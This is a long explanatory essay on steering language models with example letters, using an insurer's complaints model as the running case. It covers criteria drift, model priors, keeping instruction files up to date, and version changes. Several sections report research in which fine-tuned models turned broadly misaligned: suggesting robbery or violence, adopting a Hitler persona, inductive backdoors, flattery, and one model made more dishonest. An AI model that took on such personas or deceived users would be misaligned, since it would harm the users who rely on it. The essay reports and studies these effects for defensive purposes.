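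The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues called "criteria drift." People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two people began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Several went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their previous grades.

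The nine participants were programmers working on an assigned task, so they may have been learning what it involved. A complaints handler with twenty years' experience presumably has firmer standards. Shankar and colleagues doubted, though, that more time would have settled the criteria of the participants, who were adapting them to the model's mistakes. A handler knows what is wrong with a trainee's letter, but she may never have seen a model write a polite, fluent letter based on a policy the company doesn't have.

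Later work accepts this and builds tools around it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes scoring tools that require people to state their criteria in advance. It proposes starting instead by comparing the outputs to find what those with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest. *RubricCraft* (2026) likewise treats some criteria as existing only in relation to the outputs people have seen.

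McDermott made good use of the same tendency when he showed experts R1's bad configurations and let them object. The insurer should likewise show the handler the model's drafts before she finishes choosing examples. If she picks forty letters first, she will pick them by the standards she had before she knew how the model goes wrong. After grading a few dozen drafts, she may want to replace some of the letters. She still doesn't have to explain her whole method, but she must say what is wrong with a draft, or at least choose a letter that shows the difference.

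### What nobody recorded

A model can't learn from a letter to respond to something that appears in neither the letter nor the complaint. Suppose the colleague who warns the handler about awkward files calls to say that the company lost one customer's file twice. The handler writes an unusually generous reply, and the insurer later uses it as an example. The record contains an ordinary complaint and a large payment, but not the call, so a model may learn to be generous to anyone who complains in similar words. Similarly, the flight recordings didn't include the pilots' aiming point.

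The tutoring data had such gaps too. Cho and colleagues set aside 280 chats for testing but used only the 122 that clearly stated the math problem the child was trying to solve. If the 320 chats behind the guidance were similar, more than half of them didn't make clear what problem the expert was helping with. This could be another reason why GPT-4o learned more about tone than about teaching, since a reader can recognize encouragement without knowing the problem.

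The expert teachers also wrote their replies afterwards, working from a recorded chat. A tutor in a live lesson may remember that this child guesses when she is tired, or know what the class will cover next week. Wang and colleagues list previous interactions and future learning goals among the context that human tutors have and models lack. Their solution was to let the tutor choose the reply, a safeguard that is missing when a company sends replies automatically.

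Another approach is to have a model ask the expert for what the examples leave out. *Data Therapist* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) notes that datasets rarely include what their owners know about where the data came from and how far to trust it. In its system, GPT-4 examined an expert's dataset and asked her questions about it, while she attached notes to particular rows, columns or cells. The system was tested in a small study with four pairs of experts in fields such as accounting and molecular biology. One expert in each pair used the tool, and the other graded the resulting notes, generally favorably. With letters, a model could similarly ask the handler why two similar complaints got such different payments, and she would probably remember the phone call. But this is still an interview, so it can recover what she remembers when asked about a case, but not a cue she never noticed using.

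### Whose examples?

Experts often disagree, and written rules can hide it. All nine of Shankar's participants had a criterion against hashtags in the model's answers, but they didn't all mean the same thing. If a tweet contained "#Nike," one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. The software produced the same automatic check for both, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. If each had supplied a correct answer for that tweet instead, the disagreement would have been obvious. Examples have this advantage only when several experts work on the same cases and someone compares the results.

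Experts can disagree considerably about quality even when they use the same definitions. In Cho and colleagues' check, six tutors rated each reply, and the reliability of their average was about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging hides much of the disagreement, and by the standard conversion, the reliability of a single tutor's ratings was only about 0.4. An organization that asks one such person to choose its examples could get a rather different set from the one a colleague would have chosen.

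Mixing examples from experts who disagree can leave the model with the policy it already favored, rather than a compromise. Suppose one clerk at the shop's refund desk enforces the 30-day limit, while another refunds anything unopened. The shop gives the model four examples of unopened items returned late, two refunded by one clerk and two refused by the other. In the earlier calculation, each such refund multiplied the odds of the "unopened" policy by 19. Each refusal divides them by 19, so the four examples cancel out and the model still favors the 30-day limit by nine to one, as it did before seeing them. A real model can consider more than two policies and might conclude that the desk is inconsistent. But the shop could easily end up with the 30-day limit without anyone having decided on it.

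The researchers who taught autopilots to fly avoided this problem by building a separate autopilot for each pilot. A company usually wants one policy, so it has to choose between its experts or get them to agree. Shankar and colleagues suggest settling grades by majority vote, although a vote can overrule the one expert who noticed a problem. When more than one expert had replied to the same mistake, Cho and colleagues kept the reply with the higher score in their novice study. This was a sensible way to avoid making the novices look better than they were, but it meant that GPT-4o's scores determined which expert's reply was used.

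Companies are likely to choose experts by results too, so it matters which results they measure. At Alibaba, ratings improved, but just as many customers came back with the same problem. An insurer that takes its examples from the handlers with the highest customer ratings may be choosing people who are very polite but resolve no more complaints than their colleagues.

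## What does a model do with cases its examples leave out?

An expert system with no matching rule gave no answer, but a language model almost always answers anyway, using what it learned in training. If an insurer steers a model with forty example letters, how well the model handles cases the letters leave out depends largely on how closely the insurer's policies follow common practice.

### Filling the gap from the prior

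The prior supplies much of the common sense that expert systems lacked. Unlike MYCIN, a current language model would probably recommend fluids for McCarthy's cholera patient, even if every example in its prompt were about antibiotics. If a customer complains about a late payment and mentions that his wife died last week, the model will offer condolences and drop the handler's usual cheerful closing line, even though none of the forty letters covers bereavement. For an expert system to do this, a knowledge engineer would have had to foresee the case and write a rule for it.

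The model's prior does harm when the insurer departs from usual practice and no example shows it. Insurers commonly ask for a death certificate before they settle anything with a customer's widow. Suppose this insurer stopped asking after a scandal and now accepts a letter from the funeral director. The handler is so used to this that she didn't think to include an example, so the model asks widows for the certificate.

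People may not notice this mistake for a long time. The reply follows standard practice, so a new employee who checks drafts will probably approve it. The model will also make the same mistake every time, so no single reply stands out. R1 made hidden mistakes too, but an engineer could find and read the rule responsible, which nobody can do with a model's prior.

The insurer can test the prior, though. Before adding any examples, it can run a few hundred past complaints through the model and list the ones where the model's decision differs from the handler's. The examples most need to show how the handler decides those complaints. More letters about ordinary complaints won't help, just as examples of prompt returns of unopened items didn't change the odds between the refund desk's two policies.

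### Examples that change behavior elsewhere

Examples can also change how a model handles cases that have nothing to do with them. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

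According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not arise from training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational version is the more revealing control because its code has the same flaws, but the user wants them, for instance for a security course. This suggests that the model was learning about the author as well as the code. Someone who secretly gives flawed code to thousands of people probably doesn't mind harming them, but supplying it for a class doesn't give that impression.

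Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of the wrong-advice sets, each with 6,000 examples, made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the matching sets of correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank." Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so someone who only skims the examples could miss the more harmful ones.

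Harmless examples can have odd effects as well. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from late 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book. About 60% of the time, the model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Modern bird names did not have this effect. They also trained on a set of 90 facts about a person, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless by itself, but together they matched Hitler, and the model adopted his persona.

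### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training and fine-tuning makes some of them more prominent. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became more active after training on bad advice. Adding the feature to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced the misalignment.

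Later work found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment to as much as 62% in four open-weight models by adjusting single features. They searched a million web documents for text that activated those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of similar internal patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. The researchers identified these patterns before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have created them.

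Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model acquires one general evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the training examples. The less similar a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil did not show this pattern consistently. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing a "misalignment direction" taken from training on insecure code raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%.

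These results count against a single persona behind every case, but a model could still have several personas. Both accounts trace the spread to what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' finding is more useful to the insurer because it suggests looking for side effects first in the kinds of case that are most like the training letters but not covered by them.

### How much of this applies to honest examples?

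An insurer that fine-tunes a model on competent, honest letters has little reason to fear that it will become broadly misaligned and, for example, recommend bank robbery. In the OpenAI experiments, training on correct advice caused no broad misalignment. Training on text written by people caused it only when the model was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning or had become slightly incoherent after it.

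The effect is also much weaker in some models than in others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior on questions outside the training subject. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so going from 10% bad answers to 55% would score 0.5. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001, and scores had no clear relation to model size. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions scored close to zero.

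Insecure code, the most famous case, scored 0.00 on Betley's original eight questions in this study, but it increased discrimination by 0.18, an effect those questions didn't detect. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. They also suspect that Qwen3.8-27B's result reflects their training method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched, so a company shouldn't assume the model is immune.

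The evidence closest to an ordinary company's situation comes from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers about subjects such as economics, workplace policy and music. Nearly all the answers were factually defensible. Right-leaning economics answers moved the model to the right on most of the other topics tested, and left-leaning ones moved it to the left. The researchers also asked leading questions to try to draw out extreme views, and scored the model's answers from 0 to 1.

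| Fine-tuning examples | Extremity on hard-right questions | Extremity on hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 200 right-leaning economics answers | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 200 left-leaning economics answers | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-leaning examples made the model more extreme on hard-left questions too, nearly as much as the left-leaning ones did. Part of the change therefore looks like a greater willingness to go along with leading questions, rather than an ideology. This would matter even to a company whose examples contain no politics. In another test, 50 pieces of marketing copy for food supplements, all with research behind their claims, lowered the model's score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.59.

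Claude Opus 4 wrote most of these examples under instructions to take a particular stance, so they probably lean one way more consistently than forty letters from one busy handler would. Not every set of examples has the expected effect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer southern ones. Neither became clearly liberal or conservative, though both gave some erratic answers and sometimes couldn't explain them coherently.

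In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured side effects more systematically. They strengthened each of 24 traits in three models, using 50 fine-tuning demonstrations, eight examples in the prompt, or other methods, and measured how the other 23 traits changed. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the intended one. Some of these side effects are worrying. For example, fine-tuning on demonstrations of cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

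Examples chosen to teach no particular trait still shifted Qwen3.5-9B about half as much as a typical side effect. Across many training runs, the model drifted back toward its state before its developer trained it to be an assistant. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on fifty polite letters may therefore undo a little of that training, whatever the letters contain. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

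Reading the examples carefully can't reliably replace those tests. For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects, most with about 150 examples. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers identified the effect 63% of the time, when guessing would have got 50%. A frontier language model got 86%, so it makes sense to have a model read the examples too. Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets deliberately, so the number they found doesn't show how often such effects arise by accident. They do cite one accidental case, in which Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that business-skill data used to train the model had made it more dishonest.

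Putting the examples in the prompt seems safer than fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues found that prompting shifted GPT-4.1 in the same direction as fine-tuning, but much less. They used only five examples in each prompt, against 50 to 200 in fine-tuning, so some of the difference may come from the number of examples. A company that fine-tunes has limited control over how far a trait spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that the more strongly a model learned a trait in the training subject, the more it showed that trait in other subjects. Changing the usual training settings mostly weakened the trait both in the training subject and elsewhere. Training only the last few layers of a model reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery. Models trained to flatter people who asked legal questions flattered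 people about as often when they asked about sports.

### Copying what the expert didn't mean to teach

Most unintended lessons are more mundane than a change of persona. Every set of examples has accidental patterns, such as a typical length or a phrase that always comes before the same kind of answer, and a model can't distinguish these from the patterns the expert cares about. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several such patterns in Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, published its training data.

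Tülu 3 was trained on about 940,000 examples, and only 220 of them taught it who had made it. The answer was always Ai2, and Tülu 3 sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too. About 250 other examples contained questions about when someone invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and answers that corrected the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, made a similar mistake when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, answering that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

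Examples in a prompt can cause the same problem. In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues showed in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 tended to favor the answer that appeared most often in its examples, or the one that appeared last. If the handler paid 32 of the 40 customers in the insurer's letters, a model may be too ready to pay, even though each of the handler's decisions was right.

A model can also carry the format and length of its example answers over to other questions. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which have short answers. The model's answers became about 70% shorter, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2, barely changed. Similarly, if an insurer's examples are all brief replies to simple complaints, the model could reply briefly to a complicated complaint and leave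 out necessary reasoning.

Accidental patterns can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice removed a model's emergent misalignment and even kept it from returning when they trained the model on bad advice again. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the quick repair largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that 200 benign examples fully reversed the effect of insecure code. That may well be right, but Rao and colleagues' result is a good reason to check the length and format of the corrective examples before relying on such a repair.

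### Showing the model how to recover

A set of only successful work leaves out mistakes and what to do about them. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as looking up a policy, checking a payment and sending a letter. An expert types the policy number correctly, so her recorded sessions never show a search that finds nothing. Like the autopilots that learned from smooth pilots, an agent trained on those sessions has no examples of recovering from a mistake, so if it mistypes the number, it may tell the customer that they have no policy.

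Siyu Yuan and colleagues made this criticism of language agents in *Agent-R* (2025), and proposed a way to create the missing demonstrations. They have the agent attempt a task many times, find the first mistake it can recognize in a failed attempt, and cut the attempt off there. They then add a sentence in which the agent notices the mistake, followed by the remaining steps from a successful attempt that was identical up to that point. Agents trained on these spliced records did about 5.6% better than other methods across three simulated environments. The gain is modest, and the method requires an automatic way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. An insurer can't easily judge a letter automatically, so its handler would have to take over some of the agent's failed sessions and finish them herself.

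### Choosing examples that settle something

To find cases on which plausible policies disagree, the insurer can take these steps:

1. Have the model list several policies that fit all the current examples.
2. Apply each policy to a few hundred past complaints that aren't among the examples.
3. Show the handler the complaints on which the policies give different answers.
4. Add her replies to the examples, drop the policies they contradict, and repeat.

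Murray and colleagues' experiments directly support this approach. Their 250 invention questions were equally consistent with denying only false claims and with denying every claim of that form. When the researchers added questions about real inventions, with correct answers, the model denied fewer true claims and still denied more than 90% of the false ones.

Models can also help people find their own borderline cases. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask people what they wanted, or invent difficult cases for them to judge. People's answers often predicted their later decisions better than instructions or labeled examples they supplied without this help.

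The method only finds disagreements between policies the model lists. The model probably wouldn't list "accept a letter from the funeral director," because hardly any insurer does this and models are poor at stating rules. The insurer also needs the simpler method of comparing the model's decisions without examples to the handler's actual decisions. If no widow has complained since the policy changed, neither method will find the gap, and someone has to remember to write an example.

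### Refusing, asking and escalating

When the examples still don't settle a case, the insurer wants the model to ask a question or pass the complaint to a person. The insurer can teach this with examples in which the handler does the same. But Tülu 3's invention questions show the danger of including only one kind of example. Here, the model may learn to escalate every complaint that mentions a lawyer or a death. Each example of escalation needs to be paired with a similar complaint that the handler answered herself, to show when to escalate and when to answer.

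Models have not been good at recognizing when they shouldn't answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions that had no answer, lacked necessary details or rested on a false premise. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made them about 24% worse at abstaining. Careful instructions helped. Those models are well behind current ones, so the figures are probably out of date. But anyone could see that the test's questions were unanswerable, while a complaint that falls outside one company's examples usually looks answerable.

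The insurer could instead generate several replies to each complaint and escalate the complaint if they reach different decisions. This would catch cases where the model gives substantial probability to more than one policy, but it works badly where the prior is strong. Suppose the refund desk's model starts with 99% probability on the 30-day limit and its examples include no late returns. Ten separate decisions about an unopened item returned late would all be refusals more than half the time, even if the desk actually refunds such items.

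Any such check also takes the handler's time. Say the insurer gets 1,000 complaints a month, 50 of which its examples don't cover, and the model escalates 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The handler gets 135 complaints, only 40 of which need her. The other 10 that need her get an automatic reply, and they will tend to be the ones where the model was confident because it followed common industry practice, which differs from this insurer's. She can find them before a customer complains only by reading a random sample of the letters the model sent, including ones that look fine.

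## What does it take to keep a model steered by examples up to date?

The insurer's forty letters record how its complaints handler decided cases under the policies of the time. When a policy changes, someone has to find the letters that follow the old version and replace them. Even if the insurer changes nothing, the letters can stop working as intended if the supplier replaces the model with a newer one.

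### One change, forty letters

Suppose the insurer offers customers $50 when it pays a claim late, and it shortens its deadline from 30 days to 20. In the small expert system for complaints about delays, an engineer would change one number in the rule that defines a late claim, then check whether the similar rule about refunds should change too. The letters have no such rule to edit. The handler has to read each one alongside the complaint it answers, and might sort them like this:

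| Letters | How they relate to the deadline | What the handler does |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | The complaint isn't about delay | Nothing |
| 8 | Same decision under both deadlines, and no mention of either | Nothing |
| 7 | Same decision under both deadlines, but the letter mentions the old one | Corrects the wording |
| 3 | No payment after a wait of 21 to 30 days | Decides again and writes a new letter |

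A search for "30 days" might find five of the seven letters that mention the deadline and miss the two that call it "a month." It would also miss the other three letters, which apply the deadline without mentioning it and do the most harm. In one of them, a customer waited 24 days for his money, and the handler apologized but offered nothing because the wait was within the deadline. Nothing in the letter is false, but a model could learn from it to apply a deadline that no longer exists.

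No real letters exist yet under the new policy, so the handler has to write what she thinks she would say in those three cases. Turning three refusals into payments also makes the set more generous, and the model may copy that. Adding a refusal to someone who waited 18 days would offset this a little and show more precisely where the new deadline falls.

Then she reruns her test cases, which are past complaints that she keeps out of the prompt, each stored with the right decision. The new deadline has changed some of those decisions too. Unless she corrects them first, the model will fail the tests for following the new policy. (If the insurer fine-tuned the model on the letters, it also has to repeat the training, since editing a letter doesn't change the weights.)

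Overlooking one letter may do more harm than its share of the set suggests. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small open models up to eight examples of a hidden rule, such as which arithmetic operation to apply, and changed one example to follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 58. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81% of its wrong answers followed the changed example. By contrast, a Bayesian who saw seven examples against one would favor the majority rule by 47 million to one, assuming the two rules were equally likely at the start and one example in twenty was a mistake. The largest of these models had only 8 billion weights, so current commercial models may be harder to mislead.

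The insurer can make the next change easier by keeping deadlines and amounts in one list in the prompt and writing "our current deadline" in the letters, much as AT&T's engineers kept product facts apart from the rest of PROSE. This would have saved the handler from correcting the seven letters. It wouldn't have helped with the three refusals, because those decisions depended on the old number.

### Adding a line instead

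It would be quicker to leave the letters alone and add the new deadline to the prompt, but that instruction would then conflict with some of the examples. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studied a similar conflict in software. Coding agents, language models that write and run programs, read a project's instruction file before they start work. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another, and had two agents add a feature to each project.

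The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, pointed out that the file conflicted with the existing code in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code precedence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

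In these projects the instruction was out of date and the code was current. The insurer's new line would be current and its letters out of date, so the model would probably follow the new line. But Xu and Wu's explanation is that developers train models to rank instructions above anything they read through a tool, which is how the agents read the code. The letters are in the prompt with the instruction, so the model may give them more weight than it would give text read through a tool. The insurer should therefore add that the new deadline overrides any conflicting letter, and test whether the model complies.

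### Why instruction files keep growing

Instruction files are becoming a new generation of rule bases because adding a line is so easy. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, a 2026 study of such files, cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files. Depending on the agent, developers had revised 59% to 67% of them more than once. The median revision to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median number of deleted words was below 15 for every agent. The researchers read 100 later revisions and found new instructions in 66 and deletions in no more than 19.

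Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed individual instructions through 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, and the median file ended up with 39. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were deleted in purges that removed at least three-quarters of a file at once. In 52 files tracked through such a purge, the files then grew faster than they had before it.

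Chakrabarti thinks people forget why they added an instruction. Adding one feels safe, but deleting one whose purpose nobody remembers might bring back the mistake it fixed. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If people mainly deleted instructions that had gone out of date, older ones should have been more likely to be deleted. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the forgetting explanation.

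Chakrabarti tested a remedy that takes little effort, which is to record why each instruction is there. In a simulation, a language model maintained a prompt for 51 rounds and learned the requirements for the answers only from failures. Without comments, it ended up with about three times as many instructions as it needed. When it could attach a comment to each instruction explaining the reason for it, the excess was only 1.4%, and the answers satisfied just as many requirements. In a 15-round simulation, the excess was 13% with comments and 56% without. Only 0.9% of the instructions in real files record a reason. The handler could keep the same kind of note beside each letter, outside the text that the model reads.

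Other files get no upkeep. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of the files had never changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a file with 35 rules under a heading that still gave the total as 29. Where people do maintain a file, one person usually makes nearly all the edits. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) puts the main author's average share at 89% to 96%, depending on the type of file. If that person leaves, the successor will be in much the same position as the engineer who inherited the Hubble program.

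### How many instructions can a model follow?

Long lists do harm mainly because models don't follow every item. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500, and models tended to favor words that came earlier in the list. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, notes that most errors at high numbers of instructions were omissions. A reader of the finished report would not notice these omissions.

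Newer models do far better on this test. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated it in 2026. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that the newer models included all 500 words, and that GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when there were 5,000.

Including a word is an easy instruction to follow, though. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 constraints of different kinds, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied all the constraints less than half the time when given seven.

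Arize measured the share of instructions a model followed, while Vasileva measured the share of answers that followed every instruction. Vasileva also found that failures were nearly independent, so small failure rates compound. A model that follows each of seven instructions 90% of the time will follow all seven only 48% of the time. With 40 instructions, about as many as the median file contains, a third of the answers would contain at least one mistake even if the model followed each instruction 99% of the time.

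Vasileva's constraints are more awkward than most real ones, and few letters would involve all forty of an insurer's instructions. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, cite two studies that found no drop in compliance as real instruction files grew, though only within a small range of sizes. They also prove that deleting whichever instruction the model ignores most often can remove a useful instruction and keep a harmful one, because how often a model follows an instruction doesn't show how much good the instruction does when followed.

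### Notes that a model keeps for itself

Some developers have the model do the upkeep. In the method that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call ACE, each update has four steps:

1. The model attempts a task with its current notes in the prompt.
2. Under a different prompt, the model examines the attempt and its result, and works out what helped and what went wrong.
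3. The model turns these lessons into short separate notes. Each note has a count of how often it has helped or done harm.
4. An ordinary program adds the new notes to the list, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without help, 46.0% with as many demonstrations as would fit in its prompt, and 59.4% with notes from ACE.

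Step 4 uses a program because an earlier method, in which the model rewrote all its notes after every task, could sharply lower its accuracy. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

ACE also depends on reliable feedback. On AppWorld, where the model got feedback on whether its code had worked, it reached 57.2% even without the correct answers. When it labeled terms in financial documents and updated its notes as it went, again without the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. The insurer's situation is closer to the second case, because many customers who get a wrong letter never write back. A model that treated their silence as success would record its mistakes as methods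 that work. A bad note can also do more damage than a bad ripple-down rule, because it is in the prompt for every case.

### Rule bases written by models

A model can also write rules that an expert can find and edit. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 list concepts related to a topic, such as the writer H. P. Lovecraft, and state how they were connected. The models then did the same for each new concept. A program converted the answers into Prolog, a logic programming language, so that an expert could check each fact. Of 250 facts checked, 99.2% were correct.

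This is an impressive way to avoid the interview when the knowledge is public. But the models' output came from what they had learned in training, so the method could not have produced the insurer's new deadline. Checking facts one by one also doesn't reveal missing facts, which were R1's bigger problem.

*RuleChef* (2026) starts from an organization's own examples and corrections instead. A language model writes rules that run as ordinary code, and the system tests them on held-back cases. It then groups the failures and has the model revise the rules. An expert can also edit the rules, so the handler could change 30 to 20 in one place. Rules like these could decide whether a payment was late, but they would be little help in wording a letter to a widow.

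### When the supplier replaces the model

XCON changed only when Digital changed it. A company that rents access to a language model has less control, because suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). The company then has to use its examples on a model with a different prior, where they can have a much weaker effect, as the refund desk calculation showed.

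The clearest measurements come from Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, who had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. With the same prompt and the same 183 papers, the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with the newer version. It fell by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 papers. On a smaller sample of up to 24 papers, Guo also tested the versions in between:

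| Reviewer | Papers rated worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 still largely agreed about which papers were better, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of 57 papers, but they disagreed about how good a paper had to be to be accepted. Telling both models that about 30% of submissions get in didn't resolve this. Opus 4.6 then approved 92%, and Opus 5.5 still approved 12%. One cause was that Opus 5.5 listed more weaknesses, with a median of 27 per paper compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

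OpenAI's models stayed between 0% and 29% in every generation, so not every update brings a change this large. Guo's prompts also contained no example reviews, and including some might have kept the standard steadier. But an insurer that uses a model to judge whether a complaint deserves a goodwill payment relies on a similar threshold, and should expect it to move when the model is updated.

Updates seem especially likely to worsen behavior that the prompt doesn't mention. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Behavior stayed stable or improved in most cases but got worse in 22.9% of them, and large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. Any behavior that the handler's letters leave to the model's prior faces the same risk.

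The insurer may not even know that the model changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior in only one of the tests. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the model, but a model's output varies from run to run, so one failure is weak evidence.

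### Stored tests and cornerstone cases

The insurer can look for such changes by running its stored complaints through the old and new models. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the requests whose outcome differs, such as when one version pays and the other refuses. If 14 of 200 complaints get a different outcome, the handler reads those 14, and she may prefer some of the new decisions. She should also run the old model twice to see how many outcomes change by chance. In Guo's study, rerunning the same version moved between one and five of about 24 papers across the threshold. The count also misses letters that give the same decision but promise the customer something wrong, so she still has to read a sample of the complaints whose outcome didn't change.

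Cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules serve a similar purpose but need less checking, because each correction applies only where the wrong answer arose. In the insurer's system, adding a letter or replacing the model can change the answer to any complaint, so the insurer has to rerun every test after every change. Passing those tests shows only that the model still answers the stored complaints correctly.

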